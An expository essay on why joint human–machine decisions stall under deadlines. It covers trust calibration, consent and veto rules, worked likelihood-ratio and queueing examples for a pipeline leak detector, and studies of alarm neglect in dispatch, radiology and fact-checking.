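# Mutual distrust and stalled decisions between people and machines under time pressure

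## What does it mean for a joint decision to stall?

A joint decision is one to which a person and a machine each contribute a judgement, and which at least one of them can block, delay or reverse. Pilots often make such decisions with autopilots, drivers with automatic brakes, and drone crews with software that labels what the cameras pick up, sometimes within seconds. The deadline for a joint decision is the moment it stops being useful. The decision has stalled if the person and the machine haven't made it and carried it out by then.

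Suppose a gas detector in a chemical plant reports a leak, and a valve has to close within ninety seconds or the gas will reach a furnace. The control software can close the valve, but only after an operator confirms. If the operator confirms at second eighty, the decision is slow but still in time. If the detector is faulty and the valve closes on a healthy plant at second ten, the decision is fast but wrong. In a stall, the valve is still open at second ninety, even though the evidence may be good and both sides may lean towards the right answer.

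Waiting is harder to classify. A second detector might need twenty seconds to take its own reading. Waiting for it may well make sense, because an unnecessary shutdown also causes losses, but only while a likely reading could still change the operator's choice and arrive before the deadline. Given the probabilities and the losses, one can calculate roughly when waiting stops making sense. An operator may also decide in good time to leave the valve open. That decision is not a stall, and it may be correct, but a record of the valve's position would look the same in both cases.

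The default action is whatever happens if nobody has decided by the deadline, and it determines how much harm a stall does. In this plant, the default is that the gas keeps flowing. If the engineers had built the valve to close by itself at the ninety-second mark, the same hesitation would at worst have lost them some production.

### Waiting, checking and undoing

A joint decision can stall in at least three ways. Each side may wait for the other. For example, the software holds the valve open until the operator confirms, while the operator assumes the software would already have closed it if the leak were real. One or both may keep checking, as when the operator requests one fresh reading after another until the ninety seconds run out. Or the two may undo each other's actions, with the software closing the valve, the operator reopening it, and the software closing it again.

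These forms need different remedies. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the National Academies in the United States, draws on the researchers Chiou and Lee to distinguish coordination, which concerns "the timing or arrangement of joint decisions", from cooperation, which concerns the alignment of goals that differ. An operator and a program that wait for each other may have the same goal, and then a clearer rule about who moves first would be enough. Undoing is more ambiguous. The operator may reopen the valve because the reading looks false, or because the operator is protecting production while the software protects the furnace. In the second case their goals conflict, and a rule about timing does little to help.

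### Trust and reliance

Distrust is an obvious possible cause when two sides hold back from each other. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, has a fairly settled definition of trust. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of the field, defines it as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The National Academies' committee adopted this definition, and *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, a 2025 paper on remote operators, still quotes it.

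Reliance is what the person does with the machine's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect the result. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it. An observer who saw only what these operators did would probably conclude that they distrusted the automation.

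Experimenters do not always distinguish trust from reliance. In a study by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 participants estimated a perceptual quantity, saw a machine's recommendation, and answered again. The study measured trust by how far their answers shifted towards the recommendation. In Lee and See's terms, that shift is reliance, and trust is one of several things that could have produced it.

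Lee and See compare trust in automation with what the automation can actually do. Calibrated trust matches the machine's capability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. An operator who has little trust in a bad detector therefore does not distrust it in this sense, because that low trust is warranted. Lee and See also consider the resolution and specificity of trust. Trust has poor resolution if it barely changes while the machine's capability ranges from poor to excellent. It has high specificity if it follows a particular function of the machine, or the machine's capability from moment to moment, instead of its general reputation. Tracking capability from moment to moment may matter most for decisions with a deadline. A detector with an excellent yearly record can be useless on a morning when its sensor has iced over, and the operator may have only ninety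 seconds to work out whether that has happened.

Poor calibration leads to two kinds of error, which Parasuraman and Riley named misuse and disuse in 1997. Misuse is overreliance that ends in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they traced commonly to false alarms. For a single decision, over-reliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. As an example of over-reliance, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, and their mills lost part of the benefit.

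The evidence is mixed on whether trusting people are more likely to over-rely on automation. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman scored people on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures, while the comparison group detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a matter for further study, that trusting people may adjust their trust better when a machine's capability changes.

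Calibration also doesn't guarantee a good joint decision. The National Academies' committee cites conflicting results, along with an argument by Chiou and Lee that calibration makes no difference when the person and the automation perform well and badly in the same situations. If both miss the same leaks, for example, knowing when to defer to the detector won't help the operator catch them. Chiou and Lee also point out that a person may do well to rely on a machine that is worse at the task, if this frees the person for something more important. An operator who accepts a mediocre reading while fighting a fire elsewhere may therefore be relying on the detector sensibly.

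It is also unclear whether distrust is just a low level of trust. Influential questionnaires put both on one scale, but the committee cites theoretical arguments and some newer experiments for treating them as separate. Its working hypothesis is that actively suspecting a teammate is a different mode from looking for reasons to trust it. For example, more accuracy figures might reassure an operator who thinks a detector is right seven times in ten, but would do little to reassure one who thinks somebody has hacked it. The committee adds that people may distrust a system that performs well, because it acts on a wider range of information than they can see. This matters for stalls because a machine will often have the most to add when the person cannot see why it is right.

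### From opposition to loafing

Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, place people's attitudes to algorithms on a spectrum. It runs from opposition, which is extreme distrust or aversion, to loafing, an extreme complacency in which the person lets the algorithm do the work. Their ideal, in the middle, is algorithmic vigilance, in which the person uses the algorithm's output and stays alert to its errors. They think measures against aversion will probably matter more in the longer term than measures against excessive acceptance.

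An operator at the opposition end of the spectrum can stall a decision by repeatedly rejecting good warnings. Loafing can lead to hasty errors, but it can also stall a decision if the software is waiting for a confirmation and the operator has stopped looking at the screen. Vigilance takes time, and a check that is sensible with ten minutes left may be ruinous with ten seconds left. The spectrum describes only the person's stance, so the machine's settings and the time available must be considered separately.

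### What distrust can mean for a machine

Machine doubt is a rule or estimate by which a machine gives less weight to a person's input, or to its own judgement, and holds back. In the plant, engineers might program the software to discount the operator's input by requiring a second confirmation whenever the first comes suspiciously fast. They might also program it to discount its own detection by leaving the valve alone when its estimate of a leak falls below a set threshold. In either case an engineer chose the rule, so one can ask whether the choice was good without supposing that the machine feels or thinks anything about anyone.

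In driving, the machine's estimate may be about a person. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists driver distraction among the possible triggers for a change of control. An automated vehicle that detects it may switch back to manual. Whether the switch is wise depends on what the driver does next.

Mutual distrust means that each side gives the other's judgement less weight than its record deserves. A program that discounts an operator who is usually wrong is well calibrated, and so is an operator who ignores a detector whose alarms are usually false. Researchers have paid more attention to people's trust in machines than to machines' trust in people. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, separate trust in automation from mutual trust, and criticise an earlier survey for dealing mainly with one-way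 trust. Centeio Jorge, in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, proposes that an artificial agent's trust in the human affects the human's trust in the agent. If so, software that keeps asking an operator "are you sure?" could teach the operator to doubt the software. But this is a proposition attached to a dissertation as a claim to defend, and it does not by itself establish how large the effect is.

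### Who may act, and what silence does

The same doubt can be harmless or fatal depending on how designers have divided authority between the person and the machine. The main arrangements work as follows when the machine proposes an action.

| Arrangement | How it works | If the person stays silent until the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The machine suggests an action and the person carries it out | Nothing happens |
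| Consent rule | The machine acts only after the person approves | Nothing happens |
| Veto rule | The machine acts unless the person stops it in time | The action goes ahead |
| Override | One side cancels or replaces what the other is doing | The machine's action stands, if the machine has the power to override |
| Handover | Control passes from one side to the other | Control stays where it was, or lapses if the machine has already let go |

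Under a consent rule, the machine sends the person a confirmation request before it proceeds, and the decision stalls if the person doesn't answer. Under a veto rule, the machine proceeds unless the person blocks it, so a missing reply doesn't stall the decision, but a wrong action also goes ahead if nobody is watching. Either rule can also be reversed, with the machine approving or blocking what the person proposes.

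Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, built several of these arrangements into a simulated reconnaissance mission. The 41 participants in their analysis each worked with four drone agents that photographed people on the ground. Each figure then had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, a message suggested a type ("Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY") and the participant selected one. In the consent condition, the agent selected the type first, and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the "veto" condition, the agent marked the target by itself, and the participant could review and change the mark.

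The condition that Rebensky and colleagues call "veto" corresponds to level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation they use, at which the machine acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 5 the machine acts only after human approval, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before it acts. A wrong label on a map is easy to correct later, but with a valve or a weapon it may be crucial that the human can veto the action beforehand. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*, an editorial on the study, reports no significant difference in trust between the conditions. The study had few participants, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that the division of authority and the level of trust can vary separately.

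Override and handover are most familiar from cars. De Winter and colleagues use Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) distinction between traded control, in which the person and the computer work on the same task at different times, and shared control, in which they work on it at the same time. A driver who takes the wheel back from an automated system is trading control. So, in a sense, is a car with emergency braking that can override the driver when time is critical. Under shared control, the driver feels guiding forces on the wheel while steering, and no separate approval is needed.

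### Stalls without distrust

Silence at the deadline can have causes other than distrust. A radio link may drop so that the confirmation request never arrives, or the request may arrive while the operator is busy with five others. Rebensky and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which one operator controlled four vehicles. Workload exceeded the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and the mission suffered particularly when the task required communication. The National Academies' committee notes that when operators can choose how much the automation does, they can become too busy to change the setting, so the help stays off when they need it most.

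Quick agreement can also be a misleading sign of trust. Rebensky and colleagues cite research in which heavy workload led people to use automation even when their trust in it was low. An operator who confirms a detection at once may have no confidence in the detector but lack the time to dispute the result.

Investigators therefore have to find the cause of a stall in the details of the case. To blame the operator's distrust, they would need to show that the machine's report reached the operator, that the operator had time to consider it, and that the operator gave it less weight than the machine's track record justified. The machine's role is easier to establish in principle, because engineers can have the software log which rule held the action back and which input triggered that rule.

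## How can doubt on both sides block an action that the evidence supports?

If someone has recorded how often a machine was right, arithmetic can help show whether an operator gave its report too little weight. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

An operator and a leak detector monitor a pipeline. After a suspicious pressure reading, they have 60 seconds to decide whether to shut the line. One suspicious reading in 40 comes from a real leak, so the odds of a leak start at 1 to 39. The operator studies the pressure curves, catching 85% of leaks and giving a false alarm in 10% of cases without one. The detector, a separate instrument on the pipe that feeds the control software, catches 90% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. Their errors are independent, and a false shutdown is as bad as a missed leak.

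### What the two reports are worth together

The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if there is a leak than if there isn't. For the operator it is 85/10, or 8.5. For the detector it is 90/5, or 18. To update the odds after a report, one multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. If both report a leak, the odds become

1/39 × 8.5 × 18 = 153/39,

which is about 3.9 to 1, or a probability of about 0.80. (If the two tended to go wrong on the same readings, the second report would add less than this.)

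Shutting the line is the better choice when the odds of a leak exceed the loss from shutting it needlessly divided by the loss from missing a leak. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, take this rule from signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions about noisy signals. Here the two losses are equal, so the odds must exceed 1, meaning a probability above 0.5. To reach that level, the likelihood ratios must multiply to more than 39. They multiply to 153, so the line should close.

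The operator's report alone raises the probability to 0.18, and the detector's alone raises it to 0.32. Neither is high enough to justify shutting down the line. The case for a shutdown depends on combining the two reports, so doubt about either one can undermine it.

Suppose the operator has come to see the alarm as barely informative and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 18. The operator's odds of a leak are then 8.5 × 1.5 to 39, a probability of about 0.25. Suppose also that the engineers have set the software to give the operator's report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which makes the software's estimate about 0.41. Both estimates are below 0.5, so neither side acts, even though both have reported a leak and there is a leak in four out of five such cases.

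Only a fairly strong discount produces this result. The operator's estimate falls below the threshold only if the operator values the alarm at less than 4.6, about a quarter of its true value. An operator who gave it a third of its true value would still shut the line. The software must value the operator's report at less than 2.2.

Whether one doubter can cause the stall depends on who may act:

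| Who discounts the other's report | Operator's estimate | Software's estimate | Either side may shut the line | Software proposes, operator must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.80 | Line shuts | Line shuts |
| Operator only | 0.25 | 0.80 | Line shuts | Stall |
| Software only | 0.80 | 0.41 | Line shuts | Stall |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.41 | Stall | Stall |

If either side can start the shutdown alone, a stall after two positive reports requires doubt on both sides, because a side that weighed the evidence properly would act. If the software must ask for the operator's consent, doubt on one side is enough. A doubting operator refuses the request, and software that discounts the operator's report never sends it. Investigators therefore cannot infer from a stall under this consent rule that the distrust was mutual.

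### How strongly do people discount a machine?

A measurement from medicine comes fairly close to the drop from 18 to 1.5, extreme as that drop looks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when measured against the pooled opinion of five specialists. Some of the radiologists judged the same patient with and without the prediction, so the researchers could estimate how much weight those radiologists gave it.

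The estimate uses logarithms of the odds, and a weight of 1 means a person takes the information at full value. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave their own assessment a weight of 0.88 and the algorithm's prediction a weight of 0.26. For the invented detector, a weight of 0.26 reduces a likelihood ratio of 18 to 18 to the power 0.26, or about 2.1. An operator who used both of the radiologists' weights would put the probability of a leak at about 0.36 and leave the line running.

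The radiologists had no time limit, and their weights varied a good deal, so this is only a rough guide to what an operator would do in 60 seconds. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that a person who discounts a machine's advice, but makes no other mistake, never decides worse than they would without the machine, because whenever the discounted advice changes the decision, a perfect reasoner would have made the same change. The doubting pipeline operator therefore does no worse than with no detector. But the pair still misses the gain it could have had, and under a consent rule the operator's doubt also cancels a shutdown that the software would have got right.

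Experiments on simple alarms suggest that people's misplaced trust is more a matter of insensitivity to how good a machine is than of hostility to machines. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by how much a person's standard of evidence shifts depending on whether the alarm sounds. With the invented detector, an ideal operator would demand 171 times as much evidence from the pressure curves when the detector is silent as when it sounds. An operator who demanded only 13 times as much would show half the ideal trust on their logarithmic scale. In the experiments they review, people shifted their standard less than the ideal whenever the alarm had more than minimal value, but still followed worthless alarms to some extent. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has poor resolution, and it leads the same person to distrust good machines and overtrust bad ones.

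One set of experiments used a pair much like the invented one. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of blue and orange dots and asked which colour was in the majority. If orange counts as the signal, people working alone detected it 82 or 83% of the time, with 13 or 14% false alarms. An aid that was right 93% of the time raised their detections to about 90% and cut their false alarms to between 8 and 10%. They would have done better by copying the aid, even though the researchers had told them how reliable it was. They did no better when the aid also showed the strength of its evidence. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did, which suggests that the difficulty of combining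 two opinions only partly explains the result.

A fixed discount is still too simple a model. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people in the United States to judge from photographs whether somebody was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of initial and final answers, they moved towards the recommendation by 7 percentage points on average. The doubting operator's move in the example, from 0.18 to 0.25, happens to be about the same size.

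A fixed discount on the likelihood ratio predicts that people change their estimates most when they are undecided, but Kovach and colleagues found that they did so most when the recommendation contradicted a confident belief. An operator who is fairly sure that the pipe is sound may therefore respond more to an alarm than in the example. When the recommendation was "over 21", people who already put the probability of that above about 0.62 did not change their estimates on average. If that carries over to alarms, it could matter where the threshold for acting is high. An operator who puts the probability of a fault at 0.7 and needs 0.8 to act might stay at 0.7 when the detector agrees.

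All of these experiments measured the human half of the problem. They are no guide to the software's 1.5, which is an engineer's setting.

### When is it right to hold back?

The operator's figure of 1.5 would be right for a detector that caught 90% of leaks but also sounded on 60% of healthy readings. A less faulty detector could also justify doing nothing. If the false alarm rate has risen from 5% to just over 20%, the two reports together no longer reach the threshold, and an operator who leaves the line running is well calibrated.

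The operator may not be able to tell whether the false alarm rate is 5% or 20%. In twenty healthy readings, those rates would produce about one false alarm and four, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell signal from noise. A doctoral thesis on the same question, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), found that people came closer to the best possible performance as the aid got worse. The best strategy with a sufficiently bad aid is to ignore it, so this result is not a sign of skill.

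The software can also be right to discount the operator's judgment, if the operator is a much weaker judge. Meyer and Kuchar calculate the most a pair can gain by working together. They use a standard measure of sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between typical readings with and without a signal. Two detectors that each score 1 can reach about 1.3 together. A person who scores 1 and an alarm that scores 2 can reach about 2.06, hardly more than the alarm alone. Requiring the person's consent in such an unequal pair adds almost no accuracy and can stall the decision.

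Costs matter as much as reliability. With pooled odds of 3.9 to 1, a shutdown stops being worthwhile if a false one costs more than 3.9 times as much as a missed leak. For a real pipeline, a missed leak probably costs more than a false shutdown, which makes the stall harder to produce. If it costs one and a half times as much, the threshold falls to 0.4, and the software's estimate of 0.41 is enough for it to shut the line where either side may act alone. If it costs a little over three times as much, even the operator's estimate of 0.25 is enough, so the line also shuts under the consent rule. The stall in the example therefore depends quite a bit on the assumption of equal costs. Where a missed leak is much worse than a false shutdown, two positive reports will lead to a stall only if the distrust is more severe or leaks are rarer than in the example.

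The two sides may also weigh the consequences of mistakes differently. An operator who expects a reprimand for every needless shutdown, but none for a leak that the detector "should have handled", may want to be 85% sure before acting. This operator can fully trust the detector's report, conclude that a leak is 80% likely, and still refuse to act. The refusal looks just like distrust from outside, but evidence of the detector's accuracy would not change it.

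Finally, the likelihood ratios are averages. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* cites proofs that rules based on likelihood ratios are optimal by the classical measures. Those measures assume a decision-maker as consistent as a physical sensor, but a person's judgement varies with mental load, fatigue and appetite for risk. The operator's ratio of 8.5 may well be lower at the end of a night shift, and it is fair for software to use a lower value then.

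### When the reports conflict

In the cases so far, both the detector and the operator have reported a leak. They disagree on 22% of real leaks, with the detector alone reporting 13.5% and the operator alone reporting 8.5%. The outcome then depends on the rule for combining their reports.

| Rule | Leaks missed | Healthy readings that lead to a shutdown | Errors per 1,000 suspicious readings |
|---|---|---|---|
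| Both must agree | 23.5% | 0.5% | About 6 missed leaks and 5 false shutdowns |
| Either suffices | 1.5% | 14.5% | Less than 1 missed leak and about 141 false shutdowns |

Under the first rule, the missed leaks are the 22% on which the reports conflict and the 1.5% that both sides miss. Only the conflicts can stall a decision, because when both sides miss a leak, they agree in time but wrongly that the pipe is sound.

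Engineers face the same choice when they wire two automatic controllers to a shutdown valve. They call the arrangement "one out of two" if either controller can close the valve. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a handbook on such systems, describes this arrangement as unlikely to fail when needed but more prone to false trips. If both must agree, false trips become rare, but the consultancy Kenexis points out in *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* that the probability of failure is twice that of a single device. In the pipeline example, a leak gets past the pair if either member misses it, so the chance of a miss is nearly the sum of the detector's 10% and the operator's 15%.

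Economists have found the same pattern in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that how decision-makers are connected affects how their individual errors add up. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) applies this to committees and shows that requiring a larger majority lets through fewer bad projects, but only by rejecting more good ones.

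When a missed leak and a false shutdown cost the same, "both must agree" is much the better of the two rules, with about 11 errors per 1,000 suspicious readings against about 142. It remains better until a missed leak costs about 25 times as much as a false shutdown. Following the detector whenever it and the person disagree does better than either rule when a missed leak costs between about 13 and 44 times as much. So a designer who accepts some stalls in exchange for fewer false shutdowns may be making a sensible choice, as long as the costs are of that order.

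The operator can also trust the detector too much. If it sounds and the operator finds nothing, the probability of a leak is only about 0.07, so an operator who shuts the line anyway will be wrong about 13 times in 14. If a needless shutdown is as bad as a missed leak, that operator is in effect treating the alarm as at least 13 times stronger evidence than it is.

### Looking again

In the table, a conflict is final, but the operator and the software may each check again. If the first check and each re-check take 20 seconds, two re-checks fit into the 60 seconds, provided the valve closes as soon as the two sides agree. If each re-check resolves the conflict half the time, a quarter of the conflicts remain unresolved at the deadline, and 5.5% of all leaks end in a stall. If each re-check resolves it only one time in five, 64% of the conflicts remain unresolved, and about 14% of leaks end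 in a stall.

This calculation is very sensitive to small delays. If each look took 25 seconds instead of 20, there would be time for only one re-check, and the two figures would rise to 11% and almost 18%.

A re-check may settle a conflict wrongly. Suppose the detector has sounded, the operator has found nothing, and the operator's second look then suggests a leak. The two sides now agree, so under the rule the line shuts. But the first look still counts as evidence. If the second look was independent of it, the three results together give a leak probability of about 0.40, which does not justify a shutdown if a needless shutdown and a missed leak are equally bad. A rule that acts on the first agreement ignores the earlier disagreement, and more looks create more chances to agree by accident. If the second look merely repeats the first, with the same frozen sensor or the same ambiguous curve,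 it adds no evidence and uses up 20 seconds.

Most of this effort goes into checking pipes that aren't leaking. Out of 1,000 suspicious readings, about 142 produce a conflict, and only 5 or 6 of those involve a leak. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* treats this as a second trade-off, between the gain from evaluating a project more thoroughly and the resources that takes. In the control room, the scarce resource is the operator's attention, which several pipelines may need at once.

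### Waiting for an answer

Suppose one operator answers confirmation requests from many pipelines, at an average of two a minute. The simplest formula for a queue with a single server gives the mean time from a request's arrival to its answer as

1 / (answers per minute − arrivals per minute).

With one arrival a minute, the mean time is 1/(2 − 1), or 1 minute. With 1.8 arrivals a minute, it is 1/(2 − 1.8), or 5 minutes. An 80% increase in arrivals makes the mean time five times as long.

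The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that answering times follow an exponential distribution (many short answers and a few long ones), that no request drops out of the queue, and that the rates stay constant long enough to reach a steady average. Real requests often come in bursts because one fault can set off many alarms, so the formula is useful for understanding the general pattern but not for forecasting.

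For a decision with a deadline, the average response time matters less than the share of answers that come too late. If the operator takes requests in order of arrival, the same assumptions imply that 37% of answers take longer than a minute when one request arrives per minute, and 82% do when 1.8 arrive per minute. At the higher rate, the operator may trust the detector completely and still stall the response to most of the leaks.

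Doubt makes the queue longer. If requests arrive once a minute and the operator sends four in five back for a second look, the load rises from 1 to roughly 1.8 requests a minute. The extra checks may be reasonable for each pipeline alone, but together they make most answers late, including answers to requests that nobody doubted.

This is one reason to design the alarm and the person as a single system. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an automatic monitor that alerts a human one, who then checks the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. Designers usually choose the alarm setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the automatic monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the pair, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their joint performance. In the pipeline's case, a less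 sensitive alarm would miss some leaks. But if it cut the number of alarms from 1.8 a minute to 1, the share of late answers would fall from 82% to 37%, and the pair could easily catch more leaks in time overall.

### How stalls can lower trust further

None of the experiments above followed people's trust through a series of stalls, so what follows is reasoning from the example.

When the detector sounds and the operator finds nothing, the pipe is intact 13 times in 14. The operator is therefore usually right to reject these alarms, and may naturally conclude that the detector is poor. But this record covers only cases in which the operator saw no leak. When the operator does see what looks like a leak, the alarm is right four times in five. An operator who judges the detector by the first kind of case will discount the alarm in the second, when it should be the deciding evidence for acting.

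The software's record of the operator can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it logs every late answer as a failure to detect the leak. A busy operator's detection rate will appear to fall sharply, and a program that measures trust by this rate will give the operator's reports less weight. If it then asks for second confirmations, it lengthens the queue and makes more answers late. A program that compared the detection rate with the false-alarm rate would avoid this mistake, at least if lateness has nothing to do with whether there is a leak. Late answers would then reduce both rates in the same proportion, and the likelihood ratio of a confirmation would stay at 8.5.

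Overrides can also do damage. If either side can shut the line and the other cannot stop it, about 85% of shutdowns will be false. An operator who repeatedly has to restart a healthy pipeline has good reason to resent the rule, but may blame the detector instead, even though most of the false shutdowns come from the operator's own reports.

Prompt feedback to the operator can prevent this spiral. If both sides report a leak, neither acts, and a repair crew then finds gas escaping, the operator has strong evidence that the alarm deserved more weight. The crew will find gas in four out of five such stalls, so an operator who hears about the outcomes should come to trust the detector more. But if the crew's findings go to another department or arrive weeks later, the operator remembers an alarm that the software did not act on, and the log shows that the operator did not confirm. On the next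 suspicious reading, each side may then give the other's report even less weight.

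## Why do people doubt a machine's warning, and what does the delay cost?

People can undervalue an alarm for several reasons, and dislike of machines is only one. Studies of these reasons measure trust or people's choices more often than they measure delay.

### When most alarms are false

False alarms are the most familiar explanation. People who have answered many of them may answer the next alarm late or not at all. *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja's review of trust in human and machine teammates, cites a 2004 study in which false alarms lowered people's overall trust in a machine more than misses did. This finding is about how much people trusted the machine, not how much they relied on it.

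*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen that measured how dispatchers responded to a machine's alerts. The trial used a program that analyses live emergency calls and estimates, second by second, how likely it is that the patient's heart has stopped. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the program can show a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, were free to ignore the alert. If they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. For each call the program flagged between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

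The main analysis covered 654 calls in which a registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), and those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups took about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call to recognise the arrest. On average, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and the others 22 seconds after it would have appeared, so the alert saved a couple of seconds at best.

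If the dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised cardiac arrests about 20 seconds sooner and caught the 22 that they missed despite the alert. Those seconds matter because a dispatcher can't tell the caller to start chest compressions before recognising the arrest.

The trial could show only a small gain in the number of arrests recognised, because it included only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers working without the alert already recognised 90.5% of those, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference Blomberg and colleagues had used to plan the size of the trial. The lack of any real saving in time is harder to explain.

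The dispatchers took little notice of the alerts, about 82% of which were false. A dispatcher who judged by experience would expect the next one to be false too. But an alert was still strong evidence of a cardiac arrest. The program caught 85.0% of arrests and gave a false alarm on 2.6% of other calls, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 33, compared with 18 for the invented pipeline detector. It raised the probability of an arrest from 0.7% to nearly 18%. Most alerts were false because only about one call in 150 concerned a cardiac arrest.

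*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports a check of a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the system caught 33% of cases with a specificity of 83%, and 12% of its alerts were right. Hospital staff would probably find it about as unreliable as the Copenhagen dispatchers found theirs. But its likelihood ratio, the 33% of cases it caught divided by its 17% false positive rate, is only about 1.9. Someone who judges alarms by how often they are false will discount both systems heavily, although this is justified only for the sepsis system.

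Acting on the Copenhagen program's alerts would have led to 54 more recognised arrests across the two groups, but also to 1,519 more full emergency responses, an increase of 2.7% in ambulances dispatched. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised, not counting the benefit of recognising the others earlier. This seems acceptable if ambulances are plentiful, but less so when another patient is waiting for one.

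The trial can't show that false alarms caused the weak response. Every dispatcher worked with the same false alarm rate, and the main analysis excluded calls with false alerts. To isolate a cry-wolf effect, researchers would have to vary the share of false alerts and keep everything else the same.

### No time to check

The dispatchers also could not find out why an alert had appeared. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen program as an example of a tool that does not explain its predictions. A dispatcher who doubted an alert could only keep questioning the caller, as a dispatcher without an alert would. This may be why the two groups took nearly the same time, though the trial did not test it.

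Dreslin and Baweja found a similar reluctance outside an emergency. They analysed comments by eight national laboratory employees on a language model's answers. One participant hesitated to trust an answer about Jupiter because "I don't know the moons of Jupiter offhand". Another searched Google for independent evidence. Searching is a sensible way to check a fact about Jupiter, but a dispatcher would have to check an alert in well under 20 seconds for it to save any time.

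Giving people more information may not reduce their doubts, even when they have time to read it. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2020 experiment in which 175 people compared images with the help of a system that was between 72% and 93% accurate. They generally accepted its correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, but they also accepted incorrect advice that looked convincing, particularly for very detailed images. Extra information from the system, meant to make it more transparent, did not affect their trust.

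### Confidence in one's own judgement

People may reject a machine's good advice because they overrate their own knowledge, even if they don't underrate the machine. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Alex Moehring of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy about an experiment that separated these two errors. Fact-checkers saw a program's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode it even when the estimate was 95%, and when the program was very confident, they did worse than the program alone.

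Moehring and his colleagues compared the fact-checkers with an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of information its proper weight. The fact-checkers differed mostly because they were overconfident, treating their own information as more accurate than it was. They also neglected the AI, treating it as less accurate than it was, but this mattered less. In the chest X-ray study, which Moehring co-authored, the radiologists' weak response to the AI came almost entirely from neglect. He suggests that radiologists learn through long practice how far to trust their own reading, but have not learned how far to trust the AI.

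When a person and a machine disagree, undervaluing the machine's warning and double-counting one's own evidence can lead to the same wrong decision. Suppose that in the pipeline example a missed leak is 20 times as bad as a needless shutdown, so the operator should close the line whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 0.048. The detector sounds and the operator sees nothing wrong. The true probability is 0.071, high enough for a shutdown. An operator who gives the alarm a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 18 will estimate the probability at 0.006. One who gives the alarm its full value but counts the reassuring pressure curves twice will estimate it at 0.013. Both estimates fall below the threshold, so either operator would leave the line running.

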